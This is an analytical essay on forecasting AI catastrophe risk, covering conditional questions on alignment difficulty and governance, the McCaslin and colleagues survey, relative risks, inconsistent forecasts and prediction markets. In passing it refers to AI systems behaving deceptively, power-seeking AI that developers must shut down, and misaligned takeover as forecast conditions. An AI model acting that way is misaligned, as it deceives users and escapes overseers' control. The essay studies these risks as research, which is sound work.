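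The conditions may still be correlated. Evidence that alignment is hard might frighten governments into passing strict laws, and forecasters can allow for this when they estimate how likely each combination is. But the conditions must be worded so that alignment could be hard or easy under either strong or weak governance.

Both questions should also assume the same level of AI. Otherwise "no aligned AGI" can mean that nobody has built AGI, and weak regulation can mean that there is little to regulate. Telling forecasters to assume a typical scenario for everything else would not be enough because, as *AI safety forecasting questions* points out, they will have different scenarios in mind.

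Here is a possible pair of questions, both to be judged two years after AI first does half of the programming at the ten largest software companies.

| Condition | Resolves yes if |
|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | Three outside teams each spend a year, with full access and equal budgets, trying to stop a leading model from misleading its users, and separate testers can still make every repaired version mislead them in more than 1% of trials |
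| Governance is strong | Laws or a treaty in force in both the US and China allow inspectors to enter any data centre above a set size and halt a training run, and inspectors visited at least 90% of these centres in the past year |

The first question includes failed repairs, which the scaling question left out, and the second requires people to have used their powers as well as held them. Either question could resolve yes or no regardless of how the other resolved. Both are still imperfect measures. On the first, a model might pass because it could tell it was being tested, and misleading users is only one form of misalignment. On the second, inspections would count even if the inspectors didn't know what to look for.

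## Do forecasters treat technical ease and good governance as substitutes or complements?

A survey could ask separately about the risk of catastrophe in each of the four combinations of hard or easy alignment and weak or strong governance. The answers would show whether a forecaster thinks good governance can make up for a hard technical problem or helps only if the problem is easy.

### The two-by-two grid

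Here is an invented forecaster's risk of catastrophe in each case.

| | Weak governance | Strong governance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment hard | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Alignment easy | 10% | 5% | 5 points |

The interaction is the amount by which governance lowers the risk when alignment is hard, minus the amount by which it lowers the risk when alignment is easy:

(60 − 30) − (10 − 5) = 25 percentage points

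A positive number means that technical ease and strong governance are substitutes, so each lowers the risk less when the other is present. The calculation also gives 25 from the technical side, because easy alignment lowers the risk by 50 points if governance is weak and by 25 if it is strong.

A forecaster might give these numbers if she thinks a catastrophe happens only when somebody builds a misaligned system and then nobody stops it. On this view, success at either stage prevents most of the harm.

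Another forecaster might see the two as complements, so that each matters more when the other is present.

| | Weak governance | Strong governance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment hard | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Alignment easy | 50% | 10% | 40 points |

The interaction is now 5 − 40, or −35 points. He may think that if alignment is hard, inspectors can delay a dangerous system but nobody will learn to make it safe. He may also think that if alignment is easy, a reliable method exists, but careless companies will skip it and ambitious politicians will use obedient systems to seize power unless somebody stops them.

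The two forecasters would give different advice to a foundation that had just learned that alignment is hard. She would tell it to spend more on governance, and he would say that governance could now do very little.

### Why asking about one condition at a time is not enough

Most of the studies asked about one condition at a time, and the answers can't show whether forecasters treat the two conditions as substitutes or complements. Suppose Emma and Frank both think that each condition has an even chance of holding, independently of the other. Both put the risk at 30% if alignment is hard, 10% if it is easy, 25% if governance is weak and 15% if it is strong. Their estimates for the four combinations of conditions could still differ, so that Emma treats easy alignment and strong governance as substitutes while Frank treats them as complements.

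| | Hard, weak | Hard, strong | Easy, weak | Easy, strong | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% | +20 points |
| Frank | 30% | 30% | 20% | 0% | −20 points |

Emma thinks strong governance halves the risk if alignment is hard and has no effect if alignment is easy. Frank thinks strong governance has no effect if alignment is hard and eliminates the risk if alignment is easy. A survey whose questions each covered only one condition would not reveal this disagreement.

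The conditions may also be correlated. Hard alignment might frighten governments into acting, so that governance is strong in 80% of the hard cases and only 20% of the easy ones. If alignment is as likely to be hard as easy, the risks in the first grid (60%, 30%, 10% and 5%) would then average 25% under strong governance and 20% under weak governance, even though strong governance halves the risk whether alignment is hard or easy.

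Survey respondents therefore need to estimate the probability of each combination as well as the risk of catastrophe in it. That takes seven estimates, four risks and three probabilities, because the fourth probability is whatever remains of 100%.

### The answer can depend on the scale

Suppose strong governance cuts the risk from 40% to 20% if alignment is hard, and from 10% to 4% if it is easy.

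| Scale | Effect if hard | Effect if easy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | Falls by 20 | Falls by 6 | Substitutes |
| Ratio | Falls by 50% | Falls by 60% | Complements |
| Odds | Fall by 62.5% | Fall by 62.5% | Neither |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds fall from 2:3 to 1:4 in the hard case and from 1:9 to 1:24 in the easy case. Both falls are 62.5%, so on this scale governance works equally well in both cases.

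The result for the first grid also depends on the scale. Technical ease and good governance are clear substitutes in percentage points, but governance halves the risk in both rows, so there is no interaction in ratios. In the second grid, they are complements on all three scales.

Percentage points are usually the right measure for deciding where to put effort, because they show how much risk an action removes. Ratios are better for working out how a forecaster thinks technical ease and good governance operate. If a catastrophe requires a misaligned system and then a failure to stop it, and the two are independent, the risk is the product of their probabilities. Governance that halves the probability of failing to stop the system then halves the risk, however hard alignment is, but it removes fewer percentage points when alignment is easy because the risk is already lower. The two conditions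 therefore look like substitutes in percentage points and show no interaction in ratios.

The scale matters even more when researchers compare worried and sceptical forecasters. If a sceptic puts all four risks below 0.5%, his interaction must be smaller than one percentage point, whatever he believes about governance. A worried forecaster whose four estimates are each fifty times as high would have the same ratios but an interaction fifty times as large.

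### What the studies asked instead

None of the surveys, tournaments and workshops described so far asked forecasters to fill in all four cells of this grid, so none directly measured whether forecasters treat technical ease and good governance as substitutes.

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute came close to the right design by building four scenarios for 2030 around how sudden AI progress is and how much cooperation there is. But they used the scenarios to find policy questions and did not publish a risk of catastrophe for each scenario. The biological-risk study added safeguards only after assuming a dangerous capability, so it doesn't show how safeguards would change the risk without that capability. The public question series that followed the conditional-trees study won't show how technical ease and governance interact either, because McCaslin and colleagues paired the ultimate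 question with one indicator at a time.

### The survey of sixteen combinations

McCaslin and colleagues did ask about combinations once, in a follow-up survey in early 2024. They thought the task too laborious for the experts and gave it only to the sceptical superforecasters, seven of whom replied. It used four of the indicators that this group had found most informative:

- AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money by 2030 (administrative disempowerment).
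- Experts judge by 2030 that someone could make extinction-level pathogens fairly cheaply.
- AI kills more than a million people by 2050, and the world responds badly.
- Developers shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050.

Four yes-or-no questions have sixteen possible sets of answers. For each set, the superforecasters estimated the chance that it would occur and the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 if it did. The chances of the sixteen sets had to add up to 100%, and a spreadsheet showed each person the overall risk that their forecasts implied. They could see their earlier forecasts about the single questions and revise those at the end.

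| What happens | Relative risk | Risk of extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four events | 0.3 | About 0.3% |
| Nothing assumed | 1 | 0.94% |
| Cheap pathogens and a million deaths, whatever happens with the other two | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| All four events | 10.7 | About 10% |

Even if all four events happened, the group's average would be about 10%, below the 16.8% that the worried experts gave without assuming any of them. The superforecasters thought there was a 2.8% chance that the pathogens question and the million-deaths question would both resolve yes.

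The survey doesn't show how forecasters combine technical and institutional conditions because it has no separate condition for each. The question about a million deaths also requires the response to fail, so a no could mean that AI killed nobody, or that it killed a million people and governments then dealt with the problem. The case where a disaster leads to good governance is therefore not recorded separately. The power-seeking question also mixes the two kinds of condition.

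McCaslin and colleagues averaged the seven forecasters' chances and risks separately and then combined the averages, which is probably why the baseline of 0.94% is higher than the mean of the forecasters' overall forecasts. Five of the seven had kept their earlier overall forecasts, and adding the other two forecasters' increases to the group's July 2023 total gives a mean of at most about 0.8%.

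A group average can also hide opposite opinions. If Emma and Frank were the only respondents, their average grid would be 35%, 25%, 15% and 5%, with an interaction of zero. Readers would conclude that the group saw no interaction, although both members saw a large one. Researchers should therefore calculate each person's interaction before averaging.

### Why the separate relative risks can't be multiplied

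It would be convenient to skip the combinations and multiply the relative risks that superforecasters gave for the four events separately. These were 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4, in the order of the list above, and their product is about 1,400. Their average risk at the time was 0.25%, so the risk after all four events would be

0.25% × 1,400 = 350%

which is impossible. The real answer, when someone asked for it, was 10.7 times the baseline.

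Much of the problem is that the events overlap. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 1%, and would raise it to 5% if either of two alarms went off. Each alarm has a relative risk of 5, and multiplying the 1% by both gives 25%. But if the two alarms always go off together, she learns nothing from the second, and the risk is still 5%. Multiplying is safe if the events are independent, both in general and among the futures that end in extinction. An AI able to kill a million people has probably shown signs of seeking power beforehand, so these events are unlikely to be independent.

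There is some sign of this in the combined answers. Cheap pathogens and a million deaths bring the risk to 6.2%, and learning that the other two events have also happened raises it only to about 10%, a factor of 1.6. Multiplying their separate relative risks would give a factor of 32. (The 6.2% already includes some chance that the other two events happen, which makes the remaining increase smaller.)

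The contrast between 1,400 and 10.7 exaggerates the overlap, though. One person's hundredfold update accounts for nearly all of the 13.4, and a single strong opinion also drives the 23.2. The earlier survey averaged respondents' relative risks, so one very large value could dominate the result, whereas the later survey calculated a relative risk from averaged forecasts. The two surveys would probably have disagreed somewhat even if the events had been independent.

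### What the experts' answers suggest

The worried experts never saw the combinations survey, but one of their questions combined high investment in AI, hard alignment and little political attention by 2070. The next table compares this question with the two closest to its technical and institutional parts. The third column is 1 / P(c), the highest relative risk that a forecaster with the experts' average P(c) could give.

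| Event | Experts' relative risk | Highest possible | Superforecasters' relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High investment, hard alignment, little political attention | 4.2 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| No aligned AGI | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Failing institutions | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

The experts gave a relative risk of 4.2 for technical and institutional trouble together, three times the roughly 1.35 (1.5 × 0.9) expected if the two effects multiplied. Taken at face value, this means they saw weak governance as dangerous mainly when alignment was hard, which would make technical ease and good governance substitutes.

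However, the three questions don't describe the same conditions. The question about failing institutions has little to do with AI policy, and "no aligned AGI" may be true only because there is no AGI. The combined question requires heavy spending and a panel to conclude that alignment looks difficult. That conclusion may be a much worse sign for alignment than the absence of an aligned AGI, even with perfect governance.

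The combined event was also less likely than the other two, which allows a larger relative risk, as the third column shows. The groups of raters differed too, since five experts rated the combination and six rated each of the others.

The most important missing forecast is the risk if alignment is hard but politicians pay attention. Multiplying the experts' average forecast by 4.2 gives a risk of about 70% if alignment is hard and politicians neglect the problem. The published figures are consistent with a forecast of either 65% or 20% for hard alignment with attentive politicians. A forecast of 65% would mean the experts think governance barely helps when alignment is hard, while 20% would mean they think it is decisive.

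The same eight superforecasters rated all three questions, so their numbers avoid the problem of different respondents. Their 1.3 for the combination is also above 0.8, the product of the other two. But they apparently found "no aligned AGI" reassuring because it might mean no AGI, and the heavy spending in the combined question makes the absence of AGI much less likely. This could explain the difference without any interaction between alignment and governance.

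Ten of the 25 alignment questions from the interviews combined different themes, eight of them using "and". Three of those eight paired a technical problem or an AI disaster with a poor political response, so some experts evidently thought these belonged together. But the interviewers had asked for events that would greatly raise the risk, which encourages people to combine bad events. McCaslin and colleagues point out that without knowing how the conditions are related, nobody can tell whether their combined value is "additive, synergistic, or antagonistic".

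### Is easy alignment safe under weak governance?

The adversarial collaboration offers slightly better evidence, although it too asked about one event at a time. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 25%. It would fall to 2% if experts accepted a theoretical solution to alignment by 2030, and to 17% if there were an international AI safety body that included the US and China.

Suppose one person held all three opinions and thought that such an international body would not change the chance of a technical solution. With a solution, she puts the risk at only 2%, so the body could lower it by at most two points. She gives a solution just a 5% chance, so nearly all of the body's overall effect must come from cases without a solution, where it lowers the risk by about eight points. Measured in percentage points, she therefore treats a technical solution and an international body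 as substitutes.

A forecaster might still see technical ease and good governance as complements in proportional terms. If a solution exists, the governance body might cut her risk from 2% to 0.2%, a much larger proportional fall than the one from 25% to 17% without a solution. The calculation also combines medians that may come from different people, and the forecasts are not estimates of each event's causal effect.

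Still, the example shows that the cell with easy alignment and weak governance matters most. If a forecaster thinks the future is nearly safe in that cell, governance has very little risk left to remove when alignment is easy. If she also thinks governance helps noticeably when alignment is hard, she must see easy alignment and good governance as substitutes in percentage points. To see them as complements, a forecaster has to believe that the future is still dangerous in that cell, perhaps because companies will skip the known alignment method or because people will misuse obedient systems.

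Forecasters disagree about that cell for reasons that a question about misaligned AI may not capture. If the question asks about a takeover by misaligned systems, a dictator with an obedient AI doesn't count, so easy alignment will look safe almost by definition. The dictator may count if the question covers any existential catastrophe involving AI, which leaves more risk for governance to reduce even when alignment is easy. The same person could therefore treat technical ease and good governance as substitutes when forecasting takeover and as complements when forecasting existential catastrophe.

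### How four views combine the conditions

Soares compares the time alignment takes with the time institutions allow, and he thinks institutions are so weak that even a moderately hard alignment problem would not be solved in time. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises thought hard alignment fairly likely but expected people to contain the damage, so they thought a good response can substitute for a technical solution. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration expected engineers to fix problems as they appeared and society to give them enough time, so neither condition would move them far from their median of 0.12%. Greenblatt treats political will as a way to get more safety work done. He puts the risk of takeover at 45% in a race and 20% if the leading company slows down a little.

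None of the four has published a full grid, so these are interpretations of their arguments and a few numbers. Soares's race shows why people who agree about how the conditions work can still disagree about whether the conditions are substitutes. Suppose a catastrophe happens whenever alignment takes longer than the time available. In *AI 2040*, a race leaves about one year between automated coding and AI that can take over, and a verified slowdown leaves about six.

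| Time that alignment takes | Race (1 year) | Verified slowdown (6 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Half a year | Safe | Safe |
| 3 years | Catastrophe | Safe |
| 10 years | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |

If "easy" alignment takes half a year and "hard" alignment takes three years, the slowdown matters only when alignment is hard, so technical ease and good governance are substitutes. They are complements if the figures are three and ten years, because the slowdown then matters only when alignment is easy. Governance and the way a catastrophe happens are the same in both cases.

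In this simplified picture, governance helps most when alignment is moderately difficult. A two-by-two survey could therefore find substitutes or complements depending on the cutoff between easy and hard. Asking about three levels of difficulty would solve this. Each person would need to give eleven numbers (six risks and five chances), still far fewer than the 32 that the superforecasters gave for the sixteen scenarios.

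## Why these forecasts are hard to trust

Asking for more conditional forecasts gives people more ways to contradict themselves, and many do so with only three numbers to keep straight.

### Answers that contradict each other

A forecaster's overall risk can't be smaller than the part of it that comes from worlds where the indicator event happens. So P(U) must be at least P(c) × P(U|c). Suppose she puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1%, thinks a leading lab's AI is 32% likely to behave deceptively, and says she would raise the risk to 1% if it did. The chance of deception followed by extinction would then be

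0.32 × 1% = 0.32%

which is more than three times the chance she gave to extinction by any route. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy: judging two things together to be likelier than one of them alone.

Many forecasters in the study by McCaslin and colleagues made this mistake until the survey prompted them. The prompt appeared only once per question, and the researchers contacted anyone whose answers still didn't fit. They left one interviewed expert's forecasts for three events out of their averages because the numbers were impossible. The researchers admit that they also find such forecasts hard to make.

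A forecaster who sees the prompt knows that something is wrong but not which number to change. The table shows the smallest correction she could make to each of her three numbers. POM VOI is again the share of her uncertainty that she expects to lose by learning the answer to the question.

| What she changes | P(U) | P(c) | P(U\|c) | Relative risk | POM VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of deception | 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 10 | 29% |
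| The risk given deception | 0.1% | 32% | 0.31% | 3.1 | 14% |
| The overall risk | 0.32% | 32% | 1% | 3.1 | 17% |

All three corrections imply practically no risk if no lab reports deception, which she probably doesn't believe. They also make the question look extremely informative. The superforecasters' highest average score for any question was 6.34%, so a few people who changed their answers just enough to meet the survey's requirements could have pushed a question far up the ranking, though it is unclear whether anyone did.

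The published rule also misses a contradiction in the other direction. Suppose a worried expert puts the risk at 50%, thinks a reassuring event is 80% likely, and would lower that estimate to 30% if the event happened. These numbers pass the check because 0.80 × 30% is 24%, which is less than 50%. But the other 26 percentage points would have to come from the 20% chance that the event doesn't happen, which would require an impossible 130% risk in that case.

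A better survey would have each forecaster estimate the chance of the event, the risk if it happens, and the risk if it doesn't, then show her the overall risk these estimates imply. The spreadsheet for the sixteen combinations worked this way. If the overall risk surprises her, she has to decide which of her opinions to change. Her answers will then be consistent, but they could still be badly wrong.

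### Probabilities too small to tell apart

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also asked several hundred members of the public about the risks in its 2022 tournament. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says their answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. FRI then asked again, but requested odds instead of percentages and listed eight or ten rare events with their true probabilities for comparison.

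| Median estimate for 2100 | First version | With odds and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |

The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. Nobody had given these people a new argument about AI.

The new format came with the examples, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. A further test suggests that the examples mattered. When FRI removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. Karger thinks they may have no feel for such small numbers, or may just have wanted to say that the risk was very low. If they only meant "very low", neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is a real estimate of the risk.

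People who work on AI policy can have the same trouble. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at around 15%.

Comparisons with known probabilities can improve a forecast, at least where a true answer exists. Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does and changed her answer to one in 70,000. The true figure is about one in 50,000. This is one anecdote, and Karger says he doesn't know whether examples improve forecasts on average. When he spoke in 2024, FRI had not tried the second version of the survey on superforecasters or experts, so we don't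 know how much their forecasts would change.

Small errors of this kind greatly distort conditional forecasts, because relative risk divides by P(U). The sceptics who put the risk at 0.1% would raise it to 1% after a finding they considered 1% likely, which gives a relative risk of 10 and a POM VOI of 1.8%. If one of them really believed the risk was 0.02%, but wrote 0.1% because it was the smallest number that felt natural, her real belief would give a relative risk of 50 and a POM VOI of about 17%. A difference of 0.08 percentage points would turn a question of little interest into one of the best in the study.

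Karger hopes to learn which way of asking works best by testing people on rare events with known frequencies, then gradually moving to harder cases. An intermediate question might be how likely a random person is to die from lightning 50 years from now, when past data will be less of a guide. An early experiment led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers, but it had only a few hundred participants at that point.

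Until there is a proven format, researchers could at least ask half of their respondents for percentages and half for odds. If the relative risks differ greatly between the halves, readers will know not to take either set literally. Karger advises people who use the forecasts to try both the superforecasters' 0.3% and the experts' 3% in their calculations, and to be wary of any conclusion that changes between the two.

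### One answer in an average of eight

The method of averaging can matter as much as the format. For example, on the question about administrative disempowerment, one of the eight superforecasters would have multiplied the risk by 100, while the other seven gave multipliers that averaged about 1.

| Summary of the eight answers | Relative risk |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (the published figure) | 13.4 |
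| Geometric mean | At most about 1.8 |
| Median | Between 1 and 1.2 |

Seven people in the group were mostly unmoved and one was very alarmed, so neither 13.4 nor the median describes the group well. Readers who see only 13.4 will think the group regarded this as a grave warning, while those who see only the median will think it hardly cared. With so few respondents, there is no reason not to print every answer. McCaslin and colleagues did put their survey data online, so anybody can recalculate the averages.

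Averages also depend on who agreed to take part. According to the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, three superforecasters told Karger they were turning down the 2022 tournament because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks and didn't expect to enjoy it. Some very worried experts may have declined because they would rather spend 50 hours reducing the risks than forecasting them. The superforecasters who took part may therefore have been more worried than superforecasters in general, and the experts less worried than experts in general. Karger also warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' forecasts.

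### Forecasts that quadruple between surveys

The superforecasters' published average rose from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% in early 2024, mostly because two of the seven who answered both surveys roughly quadrupled their estimates. The other five didn't change theirs.

The two forecasters who changed their minds may have been responding to news. AI was progressing quickly in those months, and a forecaster who was paying attention would have changed her mind at some point. But the five who didn't change theirs lived through the same months, so any news that mattered must have mattered only to some of the forecasters.

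They may also have learned something from the exercise. Working through sixteen combinations of events can remind a person of dangers that a single overall estimate skips. It can also push the total up for a worse reason. Imagine a forecaster who starts at 0.1% and comes to the scenario in which all four warning signs occur. A 1% chance seems suitably small, and a 10% risk of extinction seems reasonable in such a terrible situation. Those two modest-looking answers already contribute

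0.01 × 10% = 0.1%

which is her entire original estimate, with fifteen scenarios still to go. If the spreadsheet then shows her a total of 0.4%, she might decide that she had been too optimistic, or that she had been careless with the small numbers.

The third possibility is that the forecasters' answers are unstable. The next table compares the superforecasters' one-minute ratings with the 20-minute ratings they gave two months later. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean that the first rating did not help predict the second.

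| Correlation between rounds | Questions due by 2030 | Questions due in 2050–2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event, P(c) | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| Risk if it happens, P(U\|c) | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| Value of information | 0.03 | 0.99 |

The later questions look much more stable, with a correlation of 0.99, largely because the question about AI killing a million people got one extremely high score in each round. For most of the other later questions, the correlations were only 0.1 to 0.4.

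Some individual scores changed a lot. In the quick round, every superforecaster gave the question about deep-learning revenue a score of zero, yet it came second among the 2030 questions in the main survey. One person's score for the question about extinction-level pathogens fell from 43% to 1.2%, though the researchers had only half finished wording it the first time. Twenty minutes of thought ought to change some answers, so these correlations understate how stable a carefully considered forecast would be. But they give little reason to think that a fourfold change in P(U) must have been caused by something that happened in the world.

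A simple experiment could separate the three explanations. Researchers would ask a large group for P(U) and ask again a few months later, with a random half working through the scenarios just before the second answer. News would shift answers in both halves, while the exercise would shift them only in the half that did it. Noise would move individual answers in both directions, even among people asked twice in the same week.

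### Paying for forecasts about extinction

Forecasting websites try to encourage careful forecasts by scoring people or letting them bet. Conditional questions complicate this because only one of the two conditions can come true. Metaculus uses conditional pairs, with one forecast if an earlier question resolves yes and another if it resolves no. Once that question resolves, Metaculus annuls the forecast for the case that didn't happen and scores only the other. On Manifold, the usual practice is to cancel trades on a condition that fails and return the play money.

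A forecast that assumes some event is scored only if that event happens. This rule is fair, because a person who forecasts the risk after an AI disaster should gain or lose only if there is a disaster. But it weakens the incentive to think hard about unlikely conditions. If an event has a 3% chance of happening, there is a 97% chance that nobody will score the forecast that assumes it.

A bigger obstacle is how long the questions take to resolve. The Metaculus series that McCaslin and colleagues set up in 2024 runs until July 2100, when most of today's forecasters will be dead even without an AI catastrophe. In a real-money market with a 5% interest rate, a guaranteed dollar in 2100 is worth less than three cents today. For the 2022 tournament, FRI set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 only for accuracy on short-run questions, and it used reciprocal scoring for the rest.

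Prediction markets on extinction have a further problem, because the winners could not collect. Suppose a trader believes there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone. She still has no selfish reason to buy a share that pays a dollar if that happens, at any price. Everyone, including people who are sure of extinction, would find a share that pays a dollar if humanity survives attractive. If traders cared only about profit, the price of the extinction share would fall towards zero and would not reflect the risk.

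One way round this is for an optimist to pay a pessimist $100 now, and for the pessimist to repay a larger sum later if humanity survives. Ignoring interest, a 20% risk would justify a repayment of $125. The method is useless for the sceptics in these studies because their risk estimates are so low. The fair repayment is $100.10 at a risk of 0.1% and $100.40 at 0.4%, so the fourfold change in the previous example alters the repayment by 30 cents over three quarters of a century.

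### What the posted questions show

Manifold uses play money, and its traders don't seem to have followed the selfish logic, because their prices for extinction are far above zero. The table shows Manifold's prices in May 2026 for extinction from AI by 2100 under each condition.

| Condition | If it holds | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | 13% | 5% |
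| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| After an AI catastrophe before 2050, the response is insufficient | 66% | 4% |

(The last row assumes a catastrophe in both columns.)

These probabilities can barely all be right. The overall risk has to lie between the two figures in each of the first three rows, so it can be at most 13% by the second row and must be at least 13% by the third. Both hold only if the risk is 13%, revenue is certain to keep doubling, and developers are certain never to shut down a power-seeking AI. In October 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave such a shutdown a 70% chance, which would imply an overall risk of about 35% using the third row's figures.

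This market had two traders, so it shows only what a couple of people thought worth a small bet. In a busy market, somebody would have noticed that the prices were wrong and made money by correcting them. Posting the questions has not yet produced the larger sample that the original study lacked.

### Why a conditional price is not a policy's effect

In the last row of the table, market prices put the risk of extinction after an AI catastrophe at 4% if there is an adequate response, compared with 66% otherwise. Even if thousands of careful traders had set those prices, they would not show that the response reduced the risk.

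Suppose that half of all AI catastrophes are severe and half are mild. A severe one leads to extinction 69% of the time and a mild one 1% of the time, and nothing that governments do makes any difference. Governments look competent after mild catastrophes, where 95% of responses count as sufficient, and helpless after severe ones, where only 5% do. A trader who learns that the response was insufficient should then conclude that the catastrophe was almost certainly severe:

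0.95 × 69% + 0.05 × 1% ≈ 66%

If the response was sufficient, the catastrophe was almost certainly mild:

0.05 × 69% + 0.95 × 1% ≈ 4%

The prices match the table although the response has no effect at all.

Betting would not correct this. A trader who understood that responses were useless might want to price both branches at 35%, the average risk after a catastrophe. She would lose money on both, because extinction would be much more common after insufficient responses. The market pays her for predicting what happens in each branch, not for estimating the effect of the policy.

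Hanson replied to Dynomight that decision-makers should rely on whichever version of the conditional wins bets. This works well if traders know as much as the decision-makers. Once everyone can see that a catastrophe is severe, both prices in the example go to 69%, and a government comparing them will correctly conclude that its plan won't help. But prices set long beforehand, when nobody knows how bad the catastrophe will be, can mislead the government, and all the AI prices in the table are of this kind. They also can't reflect anything that a government knows and traders don't, such as an intelligence report that frightened it into acting.

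A lottery would solve the problem more thoroughly. If chance decided whether to adopt a policy in, say, 5% of cases, and only the bets in those cases counted, then adoption would no longer be a sign of anything else. A company choosing between two advertisements might accept this, but no government would let a lottery decide whether it signs an AI treaty, and there will not be hundreds of similar treaties to try the method on.

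Surveys have an advantage here because they can hold the situation fixed. A researcher could ask forecasters to imagine a disaster in 2035, with a stated death toll and cause, and then to give the risk after each of two responses. The answers would still be opinions, but they would be about the effect of the response. *AI 2040* similarly starts all of its plans from the same point in 2029.

### Has anyone tested conditional forecasts?

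McCaslin and colleagues say they do not know whether people make accurate conditional forecasts, and that there is little experimental evidence on how best to ask for them. Most evidence on forecasting skill comes from ordinary questions over short periods. They cite a forecasting competition in which the average question stayed open for 214 days, and research by Tetlock and others in which experts beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some kinds of questions, but were much less accurate than over two years or less. Neither result is about conditional forecasts, and 2100 is about three times as far away as 25 years.

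FRI has run one experiment on a subject where the answers come quickly, using conditional trees to forecast baseball games. McCaslin and colleagues mention it in a single line and give no results. Baseball is a sensible place to start because a season supplies thousands of games. A forecaster can say how likely the home team is to win, and how likely it would be to win if it were leading halfway through. Researchers can then check whether teams in that position win as often as predicted.

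Testing people on baseball would show whether they can handle conditional probabilities when they have plenty of experience to go on. If they can't, they are unlikely to manage it for human extinction. Success would be weaker evidence about AI forecasts, because baseball has more than a century of records and its games don't resemble the arrival of superhuman machines.

Tests on rarer events would be closer to the real task but would need a great many questions. If each condition has a 20% chance of coming true, researchers who write 500 conditional questions can expect to score about 100 of them. If each outcome then has a 1% chance, they should expect to see only one, which is too few to distinguish a forecaster who correctly said 1% from one who said 0.1%.

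McCaslin and colleagues suggest trying conditional trees in fields where important questions resolve sooner. They also propose surveying the participants again from 2030, as the indicator questions resolve. This would test whether people know what would change their minds, but not whether their forecasts are right. A forecaster could raise her estimate from 0.1% to 1%, just as she had predicted, when the true risk was 20%.

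Even the narrower test will be hard to interpret. If estimates can quadruple within months, ordinary drift could easily hide an expected increase of 50% or 100%. Forecasters will also have seen several years of other news by 2030. Researchers could reduce the problem by asking for all the estimates again shortly before and just after a question resolves, and by recruiting far more than the 19 people who answered the main survey.

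Researchers don't have to wait until 2030 to begin, because the question about deceptive behaviour has arguably resolved yes already. In 2023 the superforecasters said that a yes would roughly triple their risk estimates on average, while the experts expected hardly any change. Researchers could now ask both groups whether they think the event has happened, what they believe about the risk, and how much of any change they attribute to deception and how much to other causes, including the attack on Hugging Face.
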